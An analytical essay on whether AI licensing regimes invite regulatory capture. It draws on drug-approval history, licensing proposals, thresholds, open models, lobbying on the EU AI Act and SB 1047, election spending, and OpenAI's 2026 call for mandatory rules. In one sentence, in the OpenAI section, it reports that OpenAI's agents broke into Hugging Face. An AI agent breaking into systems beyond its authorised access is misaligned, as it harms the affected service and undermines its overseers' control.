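Drug approval is the strongest example of a licence that protected the public. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. She had held up the drug for over a year when news of the birth defects arrived. The United States had few cases, most of them among families who received the drug in trials or from abroad.

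So the existing licence had already worked, but only because one official was stubborn. In 1962 Congress strengthened it. A drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, so a company could no longer get one onto the market by waiting. Companies also had to prove in controlled trials that their drugs worked. When the FDA applied the new standard to some 3,400 products already on sale, it found that about 1,050 were not effective.

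In a 1973 study, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after 1962, and he concluded that the rule had harmed patients more than it helped them. Part of that fall came before the law, and some of the missing drugs would not have worked. But delay certainly kept some useful medicines from patients, and the people who died waiting are much harder to identify than the victims of thalidomide.

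Large companies can more easily afford the trials, and Carpenter and Moss mention a study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas that treated drug regulation as a weapon against smaller rivals. Carpenter's own work offers another explanation for large companies' advantage. A regulator learns which companies submit reliable evidence, and established ones have had more chances to earn its trust, so they can get approval faster even if the regulator cares only about patients. Small firms are at a disadvantage under both explanations, so their difficulties alone cannot show which is right. A better test would be whether the FDA also turns down weak applications from large, well-connected companies, as Kelsey did with Richardson-Merrell's.

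## How could a licensing body for AI be captured?

No American agency licenses AI models, so nobody can yet check whether one would reject a weak application from a large, well-connected company. But several proposals for such an agency exist, and they leave many openings for influence.

### What the proposals contain

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known proposal for an AI licensing body at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He called for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforces safety standards and can revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* describes how politely the senators treated him. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call soon afterwards, according to Brookings'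 *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Two years later, Altman asked Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) developed the idea in more detail. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper discussed two possible licences. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a frontier model widely, and would have to meet safety standards to keep it. The developer might also need a development licence before training, because a model can leak or do harm inside the company before its release. That licence could require protection against theft and an early risk assessment. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI work, and that it could be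 too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023.

Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that September, reproduced by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models (e.g. GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses (e.g. facial recognition). To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report harmful incidents. The framework has no exemption for small firms, but it requires strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, explicitly to prevent capture and the revolving door.

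Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a similar regime, with different requirements for different levels of risk. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the plan. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law either. It would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they join a Department of Energy testing programme. That comes close to a licence, although the bill as introduced required companies only to take part in the tests, not to pass them.

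### Who must apply

A licensing law first has to define what needs a licence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that a drug regulator approves a particular molecule. An AI model is harder to define, because its developer may update it every few weeks and other firms may adapt it for their own products. The law could require a licence for each version, the original model or the company.

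The choice between licensing each model version and licensing the company can favour one kind of firm over another. If every version needs a licence, a company with a full-time compliance department can update its models far more easily than one with ten staff. If the company holds the licence, it may be able to make large changes to a model without a new review.

Companies will also argue about the threshold. Suppose the largest developer trains its models with 100 units of computing power, a new rival uses 30 and university groups use 5. A threshold of 50 would cover only the largest developer, while a threshold of 20 would also cover the rival. The largest developer might argue for 20 on safety grounds, and might be right, since the rival's model could be dangerous. It might also ask for an automatic licence for models already on sale, like the certificates that the sixteen main airlines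 received after 1938. That request would be harder to defend, because coming first does not make a model safer.

A developer could instead try to shift the duties to its customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses a mathematical model with two firms, one that builds a general-purpose system and one that adapts it to a particular field. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second firm can lead to less spending on safety than no rules at all, while well-chosen rules for both firms can leave both better off. The result is theoretical, and there are few AI rules to test it against, but it gives legislators a reason to be suspicious when a developer suggests that only its customers should need licences.

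### What tests the applicant must pass

Drug regulators usually know what harms to look for. They have standard measures of liver damage, for example, and can estimate from trials how often a drug will cause it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the possible harms from frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that even "dangerous capabilities" has no obvious or neutral definition. Someone would have to turn the phrase into a standard that models can pass or fail, and the developers know the most about their models.

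Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should try out safety practices with academics and civil society, and that the best of these could become standards and eventually law. This is a sensible way to write tests for a new technology, but it may put one company's practices into law. Suppose a developer has already spent $20 million on a testing system. A law requiring that exact system would cost the developer nothing extra but would make each rival spend $20 million, even a rival with a cheaper test that finds the same dangers.

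Industry influence could also make the licensing tests too easy. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use their own evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques to influence the law. If a regulator adopts a test that a company's models already pass, the company can carry on as before and advertise official approval.

Standards could fall even if nobody tried to lower them. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk of harm significantly higher than it would be without that access. This makes sense for any single decision, because refusing a model that adds no danger protects nobody. But once one company has released a model with a dangerous capability, the next applicant can argue that its model adds little risk. After several such approvals, the agency might be licensing models it would have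 refused at the start.

### Who runs the tests

A developer's own staff know its model best, but a manufacturer that does most of the checking can hide a problem, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine models too. They say these experts need skill, time, money and enough access to the model, because a shallow audit can create false confidence.

If the applicant chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace one that asks awkward questions. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but a shortage of auditors could still hurt new firms. Suppose qualified auditors can examine ten models a year in total, and four large developers each book two examinations. All other applicants would then have to compete for the remaining two. Government testers would avoid the commercial conflict of interest, but the agency would have to compete with the companies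 to hire from a small group of qualified people.

### Who decides

Many of the people able to judge a licence application will have come through programmes such as MATS, whose graduates also work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reviewer may have friends at the applicant company, or hope for a job there at several times her government salary, and so might go easy on it. But the hope of a job could also make her stricter, if she wants to show potential employers how much she knows.

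The industry could also influence who becomes a reviewer. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations for other people. Nothing about this polite answer was sinister, but it shows how easily a legislator who knows few experts can end up asking a company to suggest its own regulators.

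The proposals offer a few remedies besides conflict-of-interest rules. Anderljung and colleagues mention making officials wait before they can join a company they regulated, rotating officials between roles, and involving independent experts and a wide range of interest groups. A two-year waiting period would make a company's job offer less tempting, but it would also deter some skilled people from joining the agency. Anderljung and colleagues regard a lack of expertise as itself a cause of capture. Paying reviewers much more would reduce this problem, but Congress would have to accept salaries well above those of most officials.

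Established developers may have an advantage even if the agency's reviewers are honest. They have good reason to keep the agency's trust because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain for drug companies, their future profits depend on future approvals. They can also afford to wait. A start-up that spends $4 million a month needs $48 million to survive a year's delay, while an established developer can keep selling its previous model. An established firm may therefore be able to stop a rival by persuading the agency to ask for another year of tests, even if the agency never refuses approval.

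### How a licence ends

Drug regulators can take a drug off the market after approving it, and Altman's agency could likewise withdraw a model's licence. But if thousands of businesses relied on the model, withdrawal would disrupt all of them, and the agency might hesitate for that reason alone. A company that makes its model hard to replace therefore gains some protection from its regulator.

American law could strengthen this protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government must clearly define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. Once a developer has such an interest, the agency would probably have to give notice and hear objections before it withdrew a licence. These steps protect a small company from an unfair decision, but a rich company can afford to keep objecting for longer.

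Renewal can also raise barriers. If licences last one year and renewal requires a full set of tests, every holder pays the same fixed cost each year. Established firms might also report every minor fault in a rival's model, as North Carolina's dentists complained about the salons that undercut them.

### Could anyone enforce it?

In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that malicious developers would train models without a licence. Officials could make data centres report large customers, but as training gets cheaper, they would have to monitor more and more people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect licensing to delay the problem by a few years at most.

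They give the example of Falcon, one of the most capable open models when they wrote in 2023. Its developer used 384 specialised chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They estimate less than $1 million, which assumes low prices or a bulk discount, but many companies could afford even the higher figure.

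A second argument against licensing is that it would leave only a handful of companies able to build the most advanced models. A single security flaw could then affect thousands of products. If many employers used the same model to screen applicants, it might reject the same person everywhere. These companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

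These arguments partly conflict, because an unenforceable licence can't keep many rivals out, but both can be true of different firms. A law-abiding start-up might give up while a criminal group or a foreign developer carries on, which would be the worst combination for safety and competition. But a company that sells to the public can't easily hide, and training the most advanced models still takes large data centres, so licensing looks enforceable against the largest developers for now. A few years of enforceable licensing could be valuable if researchers used the time to find better safeguards.

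Kapoor and Narayanan also say that lobbying for a licence can be seen as regulatory capture, but lobbying alone is not capture.

### Power, motives and moral cover

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on Anderljung and colleagues' paper but remained unconvinced. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. If the law demands such a guarantee, developers will keep the full model to themselves and give the public a restricted service. The full model is far more powerful than the service, so the few companies that have one will have a great advantage over everyone else.

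Howard describes a real danger, but licensing would not be its only cause. OpenAI already kept GPT-4 to itself and sold access to a restricted version without any licensing law. Howard's argument is most persuasive against rules that stop developers from openly releasing models they want to release. It is less persuasive against a licence that gives outsiders more access, such as one under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would require companies to share data with independent researchers.

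The investor Marc Andreessen is more suspicious of the companies' motives. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* uses the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to argue that some AI executives want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open models. Andreessen also has a large commercial stake, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that might have to pay for licences. His objection therefore deserves the same scrutiny as Altman's proposal, but neither man's motives show whether a particular licence would make people safer. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replies that not every safety rule is regulatory capture.

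Metcalf (2025), who has no obvious commercial stake, makes a more general case for caution in *AI safety and regulatory capture*. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He thinks AI is especially prone to it because the technology is complicated, the stakes are high and a few companies dominate. Captured rules could entrench those companies, shut out smaller developers unfairly and harm the public. Surveys found 62 to 79 per cent support for regulating AI, but this does not protect a law from capture, because few voters will read its clauses. Metcalf also considers existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

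The three features show that capture could happen, but not whether it would lead to lax oversight or to rules that shut out competitors. Aircraft manufacturing has all three, and the documented problem there was lax oversight of Boeing. A start-up shut out by a rule has a fair complaint if the rule makes nobody safer, but not if the start-up is shut out because it cannot make a dangerous model safe.

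Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where a regulator can keep track of a fairly small number of firms. But a small number of firms can also organise more easily to influence the regulator, so the same condition that makes licensing more practical also makes capture more likely.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists. It accepts that many are sincere, but thinks they give established firms moral cover. It says those firms might want this cover because they face strong competition. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten others close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. This competition gives established developers a motive for capture, but it does not show that they have acted on it.

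R Street also claims, too strongly, that when campaigners and companies want the same regulation, the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for it directly. Campaigners can insist on terms companies dislike, such as legal liability or public incident reports, and a law with those terms differs from one companies would write alone. The charge that campaigners provide moral cover would be fair if they kept supporting a bill after companies had removed everything but the barrier to entry.

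R Street would rather rely on private rule-makers, such as insurers and standards bodies, that compete for the trust of users and developers, but these can be captured too. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of such competition working well, yet before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the sellers of the investments were paying for the ratings. Insurers are a better example because they lose their own money if they underestimate a risk, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

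### Is a captured licence better than none?

In a comment on the forum post *AI regulation is unsafe*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the post ignores the actual arguments for regulation. He says supporters know very well that regulation often blocks progress or ends in capture, but they argue that the danger from AI is so great that even a flawed regulator would be worthwhile.

Whether a licence is worth having despite capture depends on how likely a catastrophe is. As a rough illustration, suppose the licence has ordinary costs of $10 billion a year, capture does another $20 billion of harm a year, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The licence then pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is far below 0.3 per cent will reject the licence even if it would prevent every catastrophe,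 while someone who thinks it is 2 per cent might accept a good deal of capture.

But the second person also has to ask how capture would affect the tests. If capture only keeps out rivals, the licence may still make a catastrophe less likely. If it weakens the tests, that benefit may disappear while the drawbacks remain. High stakes can therefore justify accepting a barrier to entry only if developers have to become safer to get a licence.

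### Do size thresholds protect small firms?

A licensing law that covers only very large training runs can exempt small firms when it takes effect, and supporters often cite this exemption in reply to critics. Whether small firms stay exempt depends on what the threshold measures and why training gets cheaper.

| Who needs a licence | When chips get cheaper | When training methods improve |
|---|---|---|
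| Anyone who trains with more than a fixed amount of computing | More small firms need one | Equally capable models no longer need one |
| Anyone whose model exceeds a fixed level of capability | More small firms need one | More small firms need one |
| Only developers of the most advanced models of the day | Small firms stay exempt, and so do older dangerous models | Small firms stay exempt, and so do older dangerous models |

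If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, a licensing threshold cannot permanently exempt small firms and still cover every dangerous model, because small firms will eventually be able to build one. Legislators will then have to give up one of these aims. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for example, proposed licensing models such as GPT-4. In 2023 only a few companies could build a model like that, but many models that anyone can download now match or exceed it.

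Anderljung and colleagues report that developers commonly reproduce or improve on new results within one to two years. They recommend starting with a threshold based on computing power and refining it later. That is reasonable, but each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and a developer just below the threshold will have a strong reason to keep it where it is. CSET noted that a licensing law needs clear definitions of its key terms. The law also needs a public rule for changing those definitions, so that a company can't negotiate an exemption in private.

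A second reply is that training already costs so much that the price of a licence hardly matters. If a training run costs $100 million and the licence costs $10 million, the licence adds only 10 per cent. But the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan report that training an image-recognition system to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If other AI systems followed the same trend, the balance would change within a few years:

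| Years later | Cost of training an equally capable model | A $10 million licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10% |
| 3 | $20 million | 51% |
| 5 | $6.7 million | 149% |
| 7 | $2.3 million | 440% |

The rate for language models may be faster or slower, and the newest models may still cost far more than the licence. So the reply works for firms that want to build the most advanced models, but not for those that want to offer last year's abilities more cheaply. Established developers often cut their prices because of these cheaper rivals. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and an agency could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. Neither would help much with delay, because the agency can't give firms back the time they lose.

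Supporters of licensing also argue that established developers stay in charge if there is no regulator. This is true of safety decisions, because a company that doesn't need a licence decides for itself whether its model is ready. It is less true of the market, where the leading companies have had to compete hard without a licensing law, if R Street's figures are right. A badly designed licence could weaken that competition. It would make sense to require a licence only for models with abilities that could endanger the public, and to leave other products to ordinary law.

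### What would happen to open models?

Licensing would affect openly released models most. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. If Meta had needed a licence, withdrawing that licence would not have removed the copies. A law that makes every developer monitor its users would therefore ban open release in practice, even without mentioning open models.

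Anderljung and colleagues call open models an important public good because they lower costs and let academics study large systems. But they would hold back models with potentially dangerous abilities until developers can show that release is safe. An agency could do this by testing each open model as if users had removed its safeguards, and allowing release if the remaining risk was acceptable. This would block some open models because they are dangerous, but a general duty to monitor users would also block harmless ones, and companies that sell access to closed models would then no longer have to compete with some of their cheapest rivals.

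Those companies have a commercial reason to prefer the monitoring rule, whatever they believe about the danger, and investors in open models have one to oppose even the safety test. Foreign developers complicate both rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025, and Americans could download it. If American law banned harmless domestic open models while foreign ones stayed available, it would protect closed developers from some competition and do almost nothing for public safety.

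## Do AI companies press for stricter rules or weaker ones?

Developers of closed models would profit from a licensing rule that banned harmless open models, but that does not prove they have asked for one. Lobbying registers, public letters and election spending give a partial record of what AI companies ask for. Two research teams have also studied the question systematically, one by interviewing policy experts and the other by reading news reports.

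### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what regulation should achieve for the public and what companies wanted from it, then showed interviewees a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

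Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on businesses using a model instead of the company that built it. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and at least two of those were doubtful. One thought developers had no reason to build barriers yet because their products were not a commercial success. That is less convincing now that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, but this doesn't apply to firms that compete by offering slightly older abilities at a lower price.

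A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. None saw companies trying to capture it through governance structures, but the United States had no regulator for general-purpose AI, so companies had little structure to influence.

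Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials worry about and which solutions seem normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. To set the agenda, companies warn that regulation would make America lose a race with China, for example, or run workshops on which AI risks matter. The former staffer said companies also like to argue about technical details, where officials are bound to know less. This kind of influence is hard to trace to any clause in a law.

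Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. They add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

The interviews are better evidence of what outsiders feared than of what companies wanted. The researchers interviewed a small group of experts and found some of them through referrals, so the sample is not representative, and the table of mechanisms may have suggested some answers. The experts also disagreed about the public interest. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. A light rule that someone who cares most about safety sees as capture might therefore seem like good policy to someone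 who cares most about innovation.

### What a count of news stories can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture. These include lobbying, political donations and bribery, but also sponsoring research, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

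The two most common categories were attempts to shape knowledge and public debate, and "elusion of law", which means breaches and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument people used most often to justify such conduct was that regulation stifles innovation. It appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent.

Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private forum, from a set they chose because it dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The two groups give very different pictures:

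| | Researchers' collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Neither 40 nor 3 per cent measures how much lobbying took place. A Reuters reporter at a summit writes mainly about speeches and announcements, and a private meeting becomes news only if somebody reveals it. People who collect articles about capture will find more lobbying. Counting news stories can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments companies repeat in public, but it misses influence that companies keep hidden.

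The count also depends on judgement. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Discussion corrects oversights, but a different pair of coders might have reached a total well above or below 249.

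The list of mechanisms does not distinguish between the two forms of capture either. Both a company that lobbied for a strict licence to shut out rivals and one that lobbied against the licence would count under "lobbying". The study would therefore give little sign of entry barriers even if companies were building them.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs and that their results do not link these mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances are at best steps that might lead to capture. The paper's call to treat capture as an emergency therefore needs other evidence. Anyone investigating a particular law can still use its list to decide where to look.

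### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge describe a way to use safety research itself to resist regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and using it to change one.

Google's 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act are an example of avoidance. The draft required companies to give regulators direct access to their datasets. Google argued that this would be difficult for companies using privacy techniques that train a model on data the developer never sees. Such techniques can protect users, but they can also free a company from a regulatory duty.

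Arguments about safety testing can help AI companies change a bill. Frontier developers promise to add safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they present those tests as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, some of the same companies say the science is too young. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023. In a letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the field's immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

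These positions are compatible up to a point, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unsettled to write into law. However, legislators can require a company to test its models and publish the results without specifying the test, so the immaturity of the science is a good argument only against rigid laws.

Yew and Judge argue that evaluation research, which AI companies partly fund, makes voluntary commitments look like an adequate substitute for binding rules. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail, and they don't identify a legislator who dropped a duty because voluntary commitments seemed sufficient.

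### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

In 2023 Sam Altman publicly called for global AI regulation, months after OpenAI had privately asked EU officials for lighter treatment. Time magazine obtained a paper in which OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Systems classed as high-risk would have faced heavier duties under the EU's draft AI Act.

Other companies sought exemptions. Google asked legislators to exclude open-source software from the Act, and the final law does exempt freely licensed AI systems, except for certain uses such as high-risk ones. An expert told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to widen this exemption and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French start-up Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it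 from some of the requirements.

Mistral was a new entrant and Google an established firm, but both wanted weaker rules and tried to reduce their own burden. Stigler's theory predicts a conflict between them, with Google asking for rules that keep Mistral out.

The companies got only part of what they wanted. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models late in the negotiations, but the final Act kept duties for those models and imposed the heaviest ones on the most capable. The three governments also hoped to build up European AI companies, so they may have needed little persuasion to oppose the rules. The open-source exemption helps volunteers and academics as well as Google. Overall, there is good evidence that companies tried to weaken the Act, but weaker evidence that they captured it.

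### Who opposed SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and face possible lawsuits from the state over catastrophic harm. Four leading companies responded as follows:

- **OpenAI** opposed the bill, argued that Washington should regulate frontier AI, and warned that people and companies might leave California.
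- **Meta** opposed it, mainly because a developer that released a model openly could be liable for what others did with it.
- **Google** also objected, and asked for substantial changes.
- **Anthropic** asked for a narrower bill, without a new state agency and with less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. After amendments it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it stopped short of a full endorsement.

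The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

Large companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not by itself disprove the theory that they want barriers to entry. The bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted most small rivals, so the bill would have cost large companies money and given them little protection. But it threatened open models, which compete with the services that OpenAI and Google sell. A company that mainly wanted to weaken open competitors had a reason to support the bill, and OpenAI opposed it.

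Newsom vetoed the bill, as most of these companies wanted. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed it, so company lobbying may not have been the deciding factor.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation and blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained why powerful AI systems frightened him.

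Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported SB 53, California's narrower 2025 law, because Congress had not acted. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that many of Anthropic's customers were start-ups, so the company had no reason to harm them.

The exemption is a strong answer for SB 53, because the law is unlikely to ruin start-ups it doesn't cover. Anthropic might still gain in the way the congressional staffer described, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and Anthropic already had one. But the rivals that would have to catch up are also large companies, for which writing a framework is a small expense.

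Sacks was a venture capitalist, and his industry invests in start-ups, so he had his own interests. Wei and colleagues had questioned the sincerity of accusations of capture that suit the accuser. But Sacks's motive doesn't show whether he was right, just as Andreessen's didn't when he objected to licensing. To support his accusation, Sacks needed to identify a clause that Anthropic sought and that hurt smaller firms without making anyone safer, and he didn't identify one.

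### Rival political funds

Four of Wei and colleagues' interviewees already saw donations as an important channel of influence in early 2024, and a fifth expected them to become one. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026), it wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules that would override state restrictions. Public First, which has money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent on the other side. The midterm figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

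| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

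The funds show that AI companies disagree about regulation. Their backing also fits poorly with the idea that established firms want strict rules while entrants want light ones. Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation, is funded by both the president of one of the largest developers and investors in many small ones. Anthropic could conceivably support stricter rules to burden rivals, but the candidates Public First helped to elect include Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic too.

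It is harder to tell what the money achieved. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one. The campaign against him was a poor test of opinion on that law, since some of the advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers.

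Both networks then mostly stayed out of close general elections. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), The Intercept found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while contested general-election races received only 5 per cent of their direct spending. Leading the Future did back Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had expected to hold.

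The main effect of the $8 million spent against Bores may be to discourage other legislators from introducing AI bills. Election results wouldn't show this, and unwritten bills can't be counted, but interviews with state legislators and their staff could test whether it has happened.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In August 2025, OpenAI warned California Governor Gavin Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company asked California to go further than SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during development, including training and testing.

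On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposes common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reporting. He says the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. He wants to exempt start-ups and warns against turning frontier safety policy into a restriction on open models. He also endorses four California bills and admits that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them.

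Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so the company needed to repair its reputation. It had already begun to pay for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the law made Google and Anthropic do the same, these safeguards would no longer put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

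Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that the changes OpenAI wanted in California could create a "moat" if they eventually applied to smaller developers. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and both can be true. His own company might find customers among the firms that had to comply. The moat would arise only if the rules were extended to smaller developers, since SB 53's revenue threshold and Lehane's national proposal would both spare small firms the cost of compliance.

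A common rule can also let developers take precautions that none would take alone. Suppose three developers would each accept a month's delay for extra testing, but none wants to wait while the others release. A rule that binds all three would make everyone safer without putting any developer behind its competitors, so both OpenAI and the public would benefit.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, meanwhile funded the opposite cause. The Intercept reports that he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. He backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. These were personal gifts, so they do not prove that OpenAI's call was insincere, but they are a reason to wait and see which bills the company supports.

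### Why a weak national rule can be attractive

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that offered companies a trade. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

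Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. A company might accept new duties in return for it because doing so could save money. Suppose the strictest state's safety rules cost a developer $60 million a year. The developer trains one model for the whole country, so in practice it follows those rules everywhere. Dealing with differences between state laws costs another $40 million. Congress is considering a weaker national rule that would cost $30 million.

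| What Congress does | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Overrides state laws and adds no national rule | $0 |
| Replaces state laws with the weaker national rule | $30 million |
| Replaces them with a rule as strict as the strictest state's | $60 million |
| Does nothing | $100 million |

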